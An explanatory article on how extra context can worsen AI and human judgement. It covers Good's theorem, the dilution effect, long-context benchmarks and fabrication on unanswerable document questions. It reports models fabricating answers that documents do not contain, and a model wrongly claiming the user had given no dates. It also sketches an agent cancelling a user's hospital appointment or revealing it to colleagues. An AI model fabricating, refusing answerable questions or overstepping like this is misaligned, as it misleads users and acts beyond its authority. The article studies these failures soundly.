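# When more information makes AI judgement worse, and when AI systems should decline or ask

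## Why more information should help, and how it can hurt

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Chat assistants, search tools and coding systems run on such models. A model's output depends partly on its training, which ends before the user's conversation begins, and partly on its context. The context is everything the model is given before it answers, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and stored facts about the user. Models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel.

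Users type only some of this. Many systems use retrieval, which searches a store of documents or memories and adds the best matches to the context. Assistants may also keep a stored memory, which is a set of facts about a user saved from earlier conversations and added to later ones. For example, someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March gets a nut-free recipe in June. Adapting answers to the user in this way is called personalization.

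After a system reads its context, it can act by answering the question or, if it is an agent, by using software tools to do things like send an email or change a file. It can also ask the user for missing information, which researchers call clarification. Or it can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the information doesn't support one.

Developers have worked hard to give models more to read, and this usually helps. But in several well-studied situations, the extra material makes answers less accurate, exposes personal information to people who shouldn't have it, or leads an agent to act without good reason. These results seem to conflict with an old argument in decision theory that free information can never make a decision worse.

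### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. They could work out its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others about the race. Each figure is correct relative to the facts it is based on, and on the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, neither is truer than the other. Yet anyone who had both figures would use the one based on more facts.

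The statistician I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967, arguing that the advantage of a probability based on more evidence lies in the decisions it leads to. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory.

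A small example contains the whole proof. A driver must choose between a valley road, which is quick but may flood, and a slower road over the hill. The valley road is worth 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is flooded. The hill road is worth 6 either way. The driver thinks the valley road has a 70% chance of being open, so its expected value is 7, and without more information the driver takes it. Suppose the driver can also get a free traffic report that is right 90% of the time, whether the valley road is open or flooded. Each cell below gives the expected value of taking a road after a particular report, multiplied by the chance of getting that report.

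| | Report reads "open" (66%) | Report reads "flooded" (34%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 6.30 | 0.70 | 7.00 |
| Hill road | 3.96 | 2.04 | 6.00 |
| Better road in each column | 6.30 | 2.04 | 8.34 |

A driver who ignores the report has to pick one row and live with its total, which is 7.00 at best. A driver who reads it can pick the better cell in each column and expects 8.34. Picking column by column can never come out below the best single row, because the single row is always one of the ways of picking. Writing f(j, k) for the cell in row j and column k, Good's inequality is

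Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

or, as Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts it, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal when the news would not change the choice. If the report were right only 60% of the time, a "flooded" reading would still leave the valley road a shade ahead, at 6.09 against 6, and the driver would go the same way regardless. The report would then be worth nothing, but it would do no damage.

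Good also considered evidence that a person already has on file. He argued that looking something up in one's own records is itself an observation, so the proof covers it too, "provided that the cost is negligible" (quoted in Torsell). This comes close to describing retrieval and stored memory in AI systems, and it appears to justify adding all available information.

### What the proof takes for granted

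The condition about cost is the easiest to break. If reading the traffic report takes time worth 2 points, the driver's 8.34 points drop to 6.34, and the driver is better off not reading it. Added information has a cost for language models too, because every extra token takes computing time that someone pays for.

A more damaging problem for the guarantee is that it assumes the reasoner weighs the evidence perfectly. Good's agent updates by conditionalization, which means that when it hears the news, it changes each probability to the value that probability already had conditional on the news. Suppose the traffic report is worthless, right half the time by luck, and the driver trusts it anyway. Half the time it reads "open" and the driver takes the valley road, for an average of 7. Half the time it reads "flooded" and the driver takes the hill road, for 6. The expected value is 6.5, half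 a point worse than not looking. The guarantee can fail even without such misplaced trust. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents who are merely uncertain whether they will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant evidence. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, reaches a similar conclusion for agents who represent their uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. New information can widen such an agent's range of estimates, and the agent is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

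Good's proof also leaves out harm caused simply by someone knowing a fact. In his framework, value depends on the act and the state of the world, and knowing a fact changes neither. Schwarz gives a counterexample in which a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography and can learn the villain's name before choosing. The reader is right to refuse, because knowing the name would spoil the novel. Knowledge can just as easily harm someone other than the person who learns it. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, considers the apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and anti-discrimination rules that withhold an applicant's sex from the people making the selection. Knowing the applicant's sex might make the decision somewhat more accurate, but it would harm the applicant, and the decision-maker's calculation doesn't include that harm.

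### A ceiling for language models

A modern relative of Good's result appeared in July 2026. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for any task a model might perform. Let X be the input and Y the right output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the right output is before anyone reads the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The ceiling is the ratio of the two:

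R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the contract to "Alex, the lawyer". The address book lists four people called Alex, two of them lawyers. All four were equally likely before the request, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. The request removes 1 bit, so the ceiling is 0.5, and no model can do better than choosing at random between the two lawyers. Majumdar's first theorem generalises this. A model turns the input into an internal representation and then into an output, and each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any, a standard result called the data processing inequality. The bound is the same whatever the model's size or design. Training helps a model interpret the request, but it can't supply the missing information about which lawyer this user meant.

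The distance between the ceiling and 1 has two parts. The resolvable gap is existing information that somebody could supply, such as a codebase, a user's preferences or a fact in a database. The subjective gap is information with no fixed value, as when a user wants the better of two endings for a story. The second theorem assumes that added context bears on the answer only through the resolvable part. Under that assumption, adding context never lowers the ceiling and raises it by at most the resolvable gap. An old email naming the lawyer on the deal supplies the missing bit and lifts the ceiling from 0.5 to 1. Asking the user a one-line question would do the same, and Majumdar lists both retrieval and clarification of ambiguous specifications as remedies. Retrieving more email can't raise the ceiling for the story endings, because that gap is subjective.

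But the ceiling is a property of the task, and a model can perform far below it. If the assistant retrieves the useful email together with forty others, several of which mention the wrong Alex, the ceiling is still 1, because an ideal reader would find the right message and discount the rest. Even a forged email could not lower the ceiling, because the ideal reader knows how often such emails are forged. The actual model may fail to carry the decisive line from its input into its internal representation, or may give the wrong Alex too much weight. Its performance then drops, although the ceiling has not changed. According to Majumdar, models can also fall short because each token they write depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

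So the theorem explains why retrieval can help, but doesn't show that it will. Majumdar calls the path to perfect reliability on tasks with no subjective gap "an engineering problem", but that problem includes most of what goes wrong in practice. The paper's evidence that different tasks have different ceilings is also fairly weak. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models' scores cluster well below full marks, while on the mathematics benchmarks where their scores cluster, the top scores are near perfect. That fits the theory, but noisy grading or a weakness common to all the models could produce the same clustering.

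### People with too much to read

Psychologists had studied the shortfall in human judges long before. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, the case history of a real man in four instalments. The first gave a few lines of background, and the others covered his childhood, his student years, and his army service and the years after it. After each instalment the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five options, and estimated their chance of being right. Accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, where guessing would give 20%. Average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

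The extra pages did not make the judges less accurate, but they damaged calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. The study used only one case and one set of questions, and perhaps nothing in the file could have settled them, so accuracy would have stayed low however much the judges read. If so, the rise in confidence is, if anything, worse. Judges rely on their confidence to decide whether to commit to an answer or ask for help, and here it rose as the file got longer.

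Oskamp's later instalments contained material a clinician would want to read. In 1981, the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley tested plainly irrelevant material and found that it weakened people's use of the relevant facts beside it, which they called the dilution effect. The fullest figures come from a replication by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), *Accountability*, which asked undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The average at their university was about 3.0, and they were told to predict that figure if the information seemed useless. People who knew only Robert's study hours predicted an average that differed from 3.0 by 0.575 of a grade point, higher if he studied 31 hours and lower if he studied 3. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone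 for longer than two months, details of a kind that at least 80% of a separate group had rated as worthless for the purpose. Their predictions differed from 3.0 by only 0.315. In a second task, people judged on an 11-point scale how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, and irrelevant details reduced the distance of their ratings from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45.

Telling people to expect an interview about their reasoning made the problem worse. These participants' predictions of Robert's grades moved 0.62 away from the average without the irrelevant details, but only 0.11 with them. They worked harder, but their notes show that much of the extra effort went into finding meaning in irrelevant details such as the tennis. One participant took the two-month romance as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful student must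 be superficial.

The dilution effect has held up. McHugh and Igou, in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, published in October 2025, ran four studies with 2,535 people and found that irrelevant details made judgements of both good and bad characters less extreme, more robustly for the bad ones. The cause is less settled. Nisbett and colleagues thought that people judge by resemblance, and that someone who plays tennis and keeps houseplants seems less like the typical failing student. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, support a version of this, finding that irrelevant details that fit the stereotype can remove or reverse the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* instead attributes it to the ordinary conversational assumption that whatever people tell us is relevant. In its experiment on product judgements, the effect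 vanished when the researchers called that assumption into question.

There is also a case that dilution is not a mistake in combining evidence. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports a test with simple perceptual stimuli, which let the researchers check each judgement against the true strength of the evidence. People overrated the useful evidence when it stood alone but combined the two pieces about correctly, so adding the irrelevant piece brought their judgements closer to the truth. The same could be true of judgements about Robert, whose real grades nobody knows. Even if this objection holds, people still change their answers when given material they themselves rate as worthless, which is at odds with Good's ideal reasoner.

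### Confusion, loss of privacy and overreach

Extra information can harm AI systems and their users in three ways, which need to be distinguished because fixing one may not fix the others. One is confusion, a loss of accuracy or calibration caused by something in the context. It happens because the reader weighs information imperfectly, so a better reader would be less affected.

An AI system can compromise someone's privacy even when every answer it gives is correct. It may understand a stored fact perfectly and still pass it to the wrong person. According to the theory of contextual integrity, this is wrong because it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the fact. Better understanding doesn't prevent this and may increase the risk, since a more capable system can infer more from less information.

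Overreach means acting beyond what the evidence supports or what anyone has authorised. Good's driver has two roads, knows the value of each and may take either. An agent with access to a mailbox and a file system has no such list of options, so it must judge which actions it is allowed to take. Reading more about a situation can make a drastic action seem justified without giving the agent the authority to take it.

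One request can go wrong in all three ways. Say a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's team meeting, and the stored memory includes a hospital appointment on Friday. The assistant might confuse the two entries and move the meeting to the time of the appointment. It might choose a sensible time but tell the whole team about the hospital. Or it might cancel the appointment because that seems simplest.

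## The same question inside a longer input

An ideal reader who has the email naming the right lawyer can identify that lawyer just as well when forty other emails come with it. It is hard to test whether language models can do this, because longer inputs usually come with harder questions. Understanding a novel takes more facts and more reasoning steps than understanding a page, so a model that does badly on the novel may be struggling with the reasoning rather than the length.

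Researchers separate the two by keeping the question and its evidence fixed and adding text around them. The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long series of unrelated essays (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The correct answer is the same at 1,000 tokens and at 100,000, so any drop in accuracy comes from the added text. Leading models soon scored almost perfectly, which encouraged the belief that they could use an input that filled the context window as reliably as a short one.

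The original test is easy in one respect, though, because the needle repeats words from the question and a model can find it by matching them. Later tests keep the basic design but are harder.

### Where the evidence sits

In an early study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested answered most accurately when the fact they needed was near the beginning or end of the input, and least accurately when it was in the middle.

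Later results on position are mixed. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, moving the needle between 11 positions made no notable difference to whether models found it. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still found a U-shape on BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in long text. It grouped the questions by where the supporting sentence fell and tested three recent models at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, where one of them, Jev, dropped to 80.4%. The two studies used different models, tasks and lengths, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Position is only part of the problem, because accuracy also falls as the input grows when the evidence stays in the best place.

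### Chroma's "context rot" study

Chroma, which sells retrieval software, published its study in July 2025. Its researchers tested models at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions for each combination of needle and haystack. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham and a collection of research papers.

The researchers first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. They converted both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. For the essays, they wrote eight needles that all answered the same question, with scores from 0.445 to 0.775. When the input was short, the better models answered correctly even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the more similar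 ones. These models could make the connection in short inputs, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the drop.

NoLiMa, a test published earlier in 2025, uses extremely weak overlap between question and needle. The model must work out which character has been to Helsinki from a needle that mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. According to the summary in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. But the model also has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, a complication that Chroma designed its own needles to avoid.

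The next experiment added distractors, which are related to the question but don't answer it. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the needle gave the answer, "to write every week". The researchers then wrote four sentences that come close:

| Distractor, in short | Why it doesn't answer the question |
|---|---|
| The best tip from my college professor was to write every day | Wrong person |
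| The worst advice from my college classmate was to write each essay in five styles | Worst, not best |
| The best advice from my classmate was to write each essay in three styles, back in high school | Wrong classmate |
| I thought my college classmate's best advice was to write each essay in four styles, "but not anymore" | The speaker has changed their mind |

The researchers chose a needle that models usually found easily. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding all four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the input got longer. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models gave the fewest false answers, and the two newest tended to abstain when unsure, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often.

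The researchers compared haystacks of intact essays with haystacks of the same sentences in random order. They expected a stray remark about writing advice to stand out more in a coherent essay, but all 18 models did better with the shuffled sentences. So the kind of padding matters even when it has nothing to do with the question. Latent List, a Google DeepMind test in which a model works out the result of a series of list operations, gave a similar result. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out hurt models' performance more than padding it with print statements.

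The study's most practical experiment used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers cleaned it up, leaving 306 questions with chat histories of about 113,000 tokens each, and made a second version with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did clearly better on the trimmed version. Letting models write out their reasoning first, often called thinking, improved results on both versions but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they abstained on the full histories. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates. That reply looks careful, but the user had already supplied the dates, and the correct answer was six days.

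This comparison makes retrieval, which is Chroma's business, look better than it would in practice. Someone had already picked out the relevant passages by hand, whereas a real search tool would sometimes miss one. The trimmed scores therefore show what perfect retrieval could achieve, which is less useful to a customer than knowing how retrieval usually performs. Chroma did release its code, and researchers with no retrieval product have found the same general decline.

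It also set a task that required no searching or reasoning. Models had to copy out a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single odd word among them, such as "apples" among the "apple"s. Accuracy fell steadily as the text got longer, and models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early. When given 5,000 words to copy, the small model Qwen3-8B at one point began writing repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The output grows with the input, so this task doesn't isolate the effect of reading a long text. It does show that models can fail at a long task even when it is trivial for an ordinary computer program.

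### When the model can recite the evidence

A natural explanation for these results is that models fail to find the evidence, in which case better searching would fix the problem. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this explanation by making the evidence very easy to find. They split standard short problems into evidence and question, then put the evidence in one piece at the very beginning and the question at the very end, with essays as filler in between.

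They then ran two separate tests. In one, the model just answered the question. In the other, it first had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. The table gives percentages for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Model and task | Correct answers, no filler | Correct answers, 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, no filler | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens |
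|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three listed numbers | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama, maths word problems | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama, multiple-choice knowledge | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama, writing code | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral, adding three listed numbers | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, maths word problems | 70.6 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |
| Mistral, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |
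| Mistral, writing code | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

The clearest cases are Llama on the knowledge questions and Mistral on the sums, where accuracy fell sharply but recitation hardly changed. Other cases are less clear, such as Mistral on the knowledge questions, where recitation also got much worse at 30,000 tokens, close to the model's 32,000-token limit. But much of the accuracy loss came earlier. With 7,500 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy on those questions had already dropped by 13.9 points, while its recitation had improved slightly.

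The argument has a gap, because a model that retrieves the evidence perfectly when told to recite it may still not retrieve it when told only to answer. The researchers' further experiments help address this by leaving the model progressively less to search through.

The researchers first replaced the essays with blank space. This helped in most cases, but with 30,000 blank tokens Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and Mistral lost 30 on the maths problems. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, which contained nothing that could have misled it about the value of x2, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3.

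Next they moved the blanks to the front, so that the evidence was beside the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, so the distance between the evidence and the question can't be the only cause.

In the last version, the researchers put the filler back between the evidence and the question but masked it, so the model's calculations skipped it. The model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short problem, but their positions were further apart. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 50 points on both the sums and the coding. Distraction by the filler can't be the cause here, since the model never processed any. Together, the two versions show that neither distance nor distraction alone explains the whole drop in accuracy.

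These are small models from 2024, and Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Blank filler hurt larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o got every sum right at all lengths and lost only 7 points on the maths problems at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths. The figures for Claude are best ignored, because the rows for two unrelated tasks are identical. The researchers didn't give the larger models 30,000 tokens of real text in this set of tests, so the results don't show how they would perform with it.

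The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only that copy. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a set of questions about long collections of documents. The method works only if the model copies out the right material. When the small open models they tested failed to do this on the harder document questions, their scores got worse.

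### Tracking changes and learning patterns

By late 2026 the leading models were far better at finding facts, and tests of other abilities were more revealing. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes recall, where the answer is written somewhere in the input, from two abilities where it isn't.

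State tracking means following a series of changes and working out the final state. In one of the six tasks, a hundred tables each have five cups, three of which hide balls. The input lists one swap after another, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Other tasks involve the orders in a simulated market or the code in a real software project after many edits.

Pattern learning means working out habits from many examples and using them to make predictions. A model might read a long record of rock-paper-scissors games and estimate how likely each player is to make each move. It might also read hundreds of games by a strong chess player and predict the next move in a position new to that player.

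The best commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall at 512,000 tokens. On the cups, coins and market-order tasks, they often did no better than simple guesses, such as choosing random cups for the balls. Many barely beat such guesses on pattern learning. Open models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens but had the same weaknesses. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall changed little, while performance on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% of its starting level.

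For state tracking, some decline is understandable. The amount to remember stays the same, and a patient person with pencil and paper could do the task perfectly, but a longer input means more swaps, and missing one can spoil the answer.

Pattern learning should go the other way. Suppose a player chooses rock with a fixed probability p, and a reader estimates p from the share of rocks in n games. The typical error is

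√(p(1 − p) / n)

If p is one half, that comes to 5 percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. As in Good's theorem, a reader who can't cope with the longer record could throw most of it away and do as well as before. Yen and colleagues found that some strong models improved at moderate lengths but got worse at longer ones. At those longer lengths, the models would have done better with most of their evidence deleted.

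Low scores on the tasks that ask for predictions of market movements are weak evidence of poor reading, because even an excellent forecaster might barely beat guessing. Chess and rock-paper-scissors are fairer tests. The researchers also told models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code. A system that could write a short program to follow the cups would probably have no trouble, so the results measure only what models can do by reading.

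Letting models think for longer often didn't help. Some models did worse after they were trained to reason. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improved some results, but raising it to 32,000 brought no further gain. One Qwen model wrote out the swaps one at a time and reached its limit before giving an answer. On a market task, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered with the last number listed because that rule fit two of the examples. It never checked the rule against the many other examples in its input, and its answer was wrong.

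### When length does little harm

There is a good case that the problem depends more on the task than on the number of tokens. Near-perfect recall at 512,000 tokens is an achievement, and it may be all that matters to someone looking for one clause in a large contract.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, reversed the usual design by keeping the length roughly constant and changing the difficulty. In one task, models searched about 128,000 tokens of random strings of letters for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Leading models did quite well on several of the basic versions, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers added eight near misses, each with two strings in the wrong order. In a related task, most models also got worse when asked for all the matching sequences instead of just one, even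 though the text still contained only one. Since the length stayed roughly the same, it can't have caused these drops. However, the experiment doesn't show whether near misses would lower scores as much in a short text, and the distractor results suggest that length and difficulty make each other's effects worse.

A pilot by Anchan and Sen poses a more direct challenge. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, 100 arithmetic problems twice each at five lengths, with up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose in front. The model got 5.5% of answers wrong with no padding and 6.0% with the most. The test was small and could have missed a change of about four points, but a collapse like Llama's would have been obvious. In the closest comparison from Du and colleagues, which put blanks in front of the evidence, the two models lost 7 or 8 points on maths problems, so the results conflict less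 than they first seem to.

In the same pilot, the model also failed to follow a formatting instruction when the input was long. The instruction, at the very top, told it to end with its answer on a separate line in a set format. It always did so with no padding, but left the line out 25.5% of the time at 63,000 tokens. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 cases. A person reading the reply would hardly notice the missing line, but a program looking for it would count all 51 replies as failures. The same thousand responses therefore show either no effect of length or a large one, depending on how one marks them.

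Arithmetic with padding in front also lets the model ignore everything it doesn't need. In a second experiment, the same model kept a running account balance, one transaction at a time, where some entries cancelled or released amounts from several steps earlier. Each transaction added about 400 tokens. The failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when the input was below 2,000 tokens to about 71% above 36,000. Some of that rise has other causes, because percentage fees are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong, and some calls ran out of space to answer. Without those steps, the rate still rose from 2.1% to 59.9%. The record also contained the model's own earlier mistakes, which may have led to more, so length was not the only thing that changed.

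In another version, a new copy of the model took over every five transactions with a short note from the previous one. The final balance was right more often than with a single long record, even though the notes left things out. It was right 64% of the time compared with 49% over 20 transactions, and 10% compared with 0% over 100.

Forgetting the format can't explain every drop in accuracy. Jev, the model from the study of position, chooses from a fixed list of options and writes no text, so it has no format to forget. Its accuracy on LongBench, a set of questions about long documents, still fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The questions were different at each length, and those about longer documents may have been harder. But Duan and colleagues found that Jev and the two ordinary language models they tested also did worse on longer inputs in tests that pad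 the same kind of problem to different lengths.

### Why accuracy falls

The best-supported explanation so far is attention dilution. Language models of the usual design use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should contribute to the next step. The model gives every token a score s and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

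Suppose the relevant token scores 8 and every filler token scores 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token gets 75% of the total when there are 1,000 filler tokens. With 100,000, it gets only 2.9% because there are so many more filler tokens, even though it still scores far higher than each of them.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a whole collection of documents and name the one that answered a query. On a standard set of web searches, it was right 95.8% of the time when the collection was about 45,000 tokens long and 0.2% of the time at around a million. At one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Parts of the model still ranked the right document first more often than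 the model named it, so some of the information was present in the model but didn't reach the answer.

They then tried two changes to fix the fault. The first multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the size of the collection. In the example above, raising the score of 8 in proportion to the logarithm of the number of filler tokens makes it 13.3 at 100,000 tokens, which brings the relevant token's share back up to 86%. The second limits how many documents some layers can attend to. Together, the two changes raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they altered the suspected cause and accuracy improved.

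Most of the original fall remained, though, because the bigger collections contained more documents that looked right, which made the search harder. A conventional search system built on the same small model also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. Dilution seems to explain why the model did so much worse than ordinary search, but much less of the decline that both shared. The model had also trained on collections of only 256 documents and was now reading 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second model, but it is unknown whether dilution matters as much in the largest commercial models.

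Dilution can't explain the drop in scores with masked filler, because the masked filler received no attention. Du and colleagues suggest that models may handle long distances badly because their training includes far fewer examples in which related pieces of text are tens of thousands of tokens apart. This explanation fits the masked test, where only distance changed, and may also fit the commercial models' steadier scores. The study didn't retrain a model on longer distances to see whether the problem went away, so the explanation remains a reasonable inference.

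Other explanations are more tentative. Anchan and Sen suggest that instructions have less effect when they are farther away, and that repeating the format next to the question should fix the missing answer lines, but they didn't test this fix. Yen and colleagues think current models are bad at tracking a changing situation internally, which would explain why the models write out every step until they run out of room. Their evidence comes mainly from reading failed attempts.

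None of these explains why the models did better on the jumbled essays, which had the same number of tokens and the same range of distances as the intact versions. Coherent prose may draw more attention away from the needle than scrambled sentences do. Chroma suggests looking inside the models to find out, but its study tested only their outputs.

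## Questions the supplied documents do not answer

In most of those tests, the input contained the answer or enough to work it out. But people also ask about things their documents don't cover, often because they haven't read them. The system should then say that the answer isn't there, because any specific answer would be a fabrication, even if it happened to be true.

### One question, four files

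Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice they must give to end their lease at 14 Mill Lane, and attaches a file.

| What reaches the model | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the upload failed | Tell the tenant that no lease arrived and ask for it |
| The manual for the flat's boiler | Tell the tenant that the file is a boiler manual and has no notice period in it |
| The lease for 16 Mill Lane, from the same landlord, with 60 days' notice | Tell the tenant that this lease is for another address and ask for the right one |
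| The lease for 14 Mill Lane, with 90 days' notice | "90 days", with the clause number |

A model given no document at all can still produce a typical notice period from its training and present it as the tenant's own. Anthropic tests for this with 500 prompts that have a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that these models invent missing inputs less often than earlier ones.

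The neighbour's lease is the hardest of the four. It has the right kind of clause, with a number in the right place, and only the address is wrong. It works like Chroma's distractors, except that the file doesn't also contain a correct sentence.

The documents may also answer only part of a request. If the tenant asks about the notice period and the fee for leaving early, but the lease covers only the notice period, the model should answer the first question and abstain on the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests score a single answer per question, so they can't measure whether a model does this.

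### Documents written from a database

A tester measuring fabrication has to be sure the documents don't contain the answer. With real documents, that means reading all of them, and even then a model may know the answer from its training. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids both problems by creating the facts before the documents.

A program invents people, companies, properties and contract terms and stores them in a database. It then produces leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations by filling in templates, and no language model writes any of the text. Roig's earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), explains how the program keeps these documents consistent, so that the agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation.

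Most of the questions have answers in the documents, such as a monthly rent or the number of leases a landlord holds. The rest are probes, which the documents do not answer. Some probes are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, with a plausible name taken from the unused part of the program's list. Others are about a detail that a lease lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

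Any specific answer about the invented names must be a fabrication, because the model can't have misread a real entry or remembered the fact from training. The tester therefore doesn't need a second model to judge the reply. The pet deposit is slightly more ambiguous, since a reader might take a missing clause to mean that the deposit is zero.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He ran each model on the questions eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of probes on which the model fabricated an answer at the temperature that suited it best.

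| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

The median model fabricated answers to about 25% of the unanswerable questions at the shortest length. If one question in ten has no answer in the files, such a model fabricates answers to 2.5% of all the questions people ask it.

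Most of the study's 172 billion tokens were used to reread the same documents, which improves reliability less than adding new questions does. Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 40.9% of probes at 32,000 tokens in Roig's first study and 7.04% in the second. The first figure came from only about 11 different probes, each asked eight times.

### More text, more near matches

As inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models that could take the longer input. From 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, it rose for nine of the 11 models that could take 200,000. Not all the exceptions improved overall. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fabricated less at 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy fell by 10 points.

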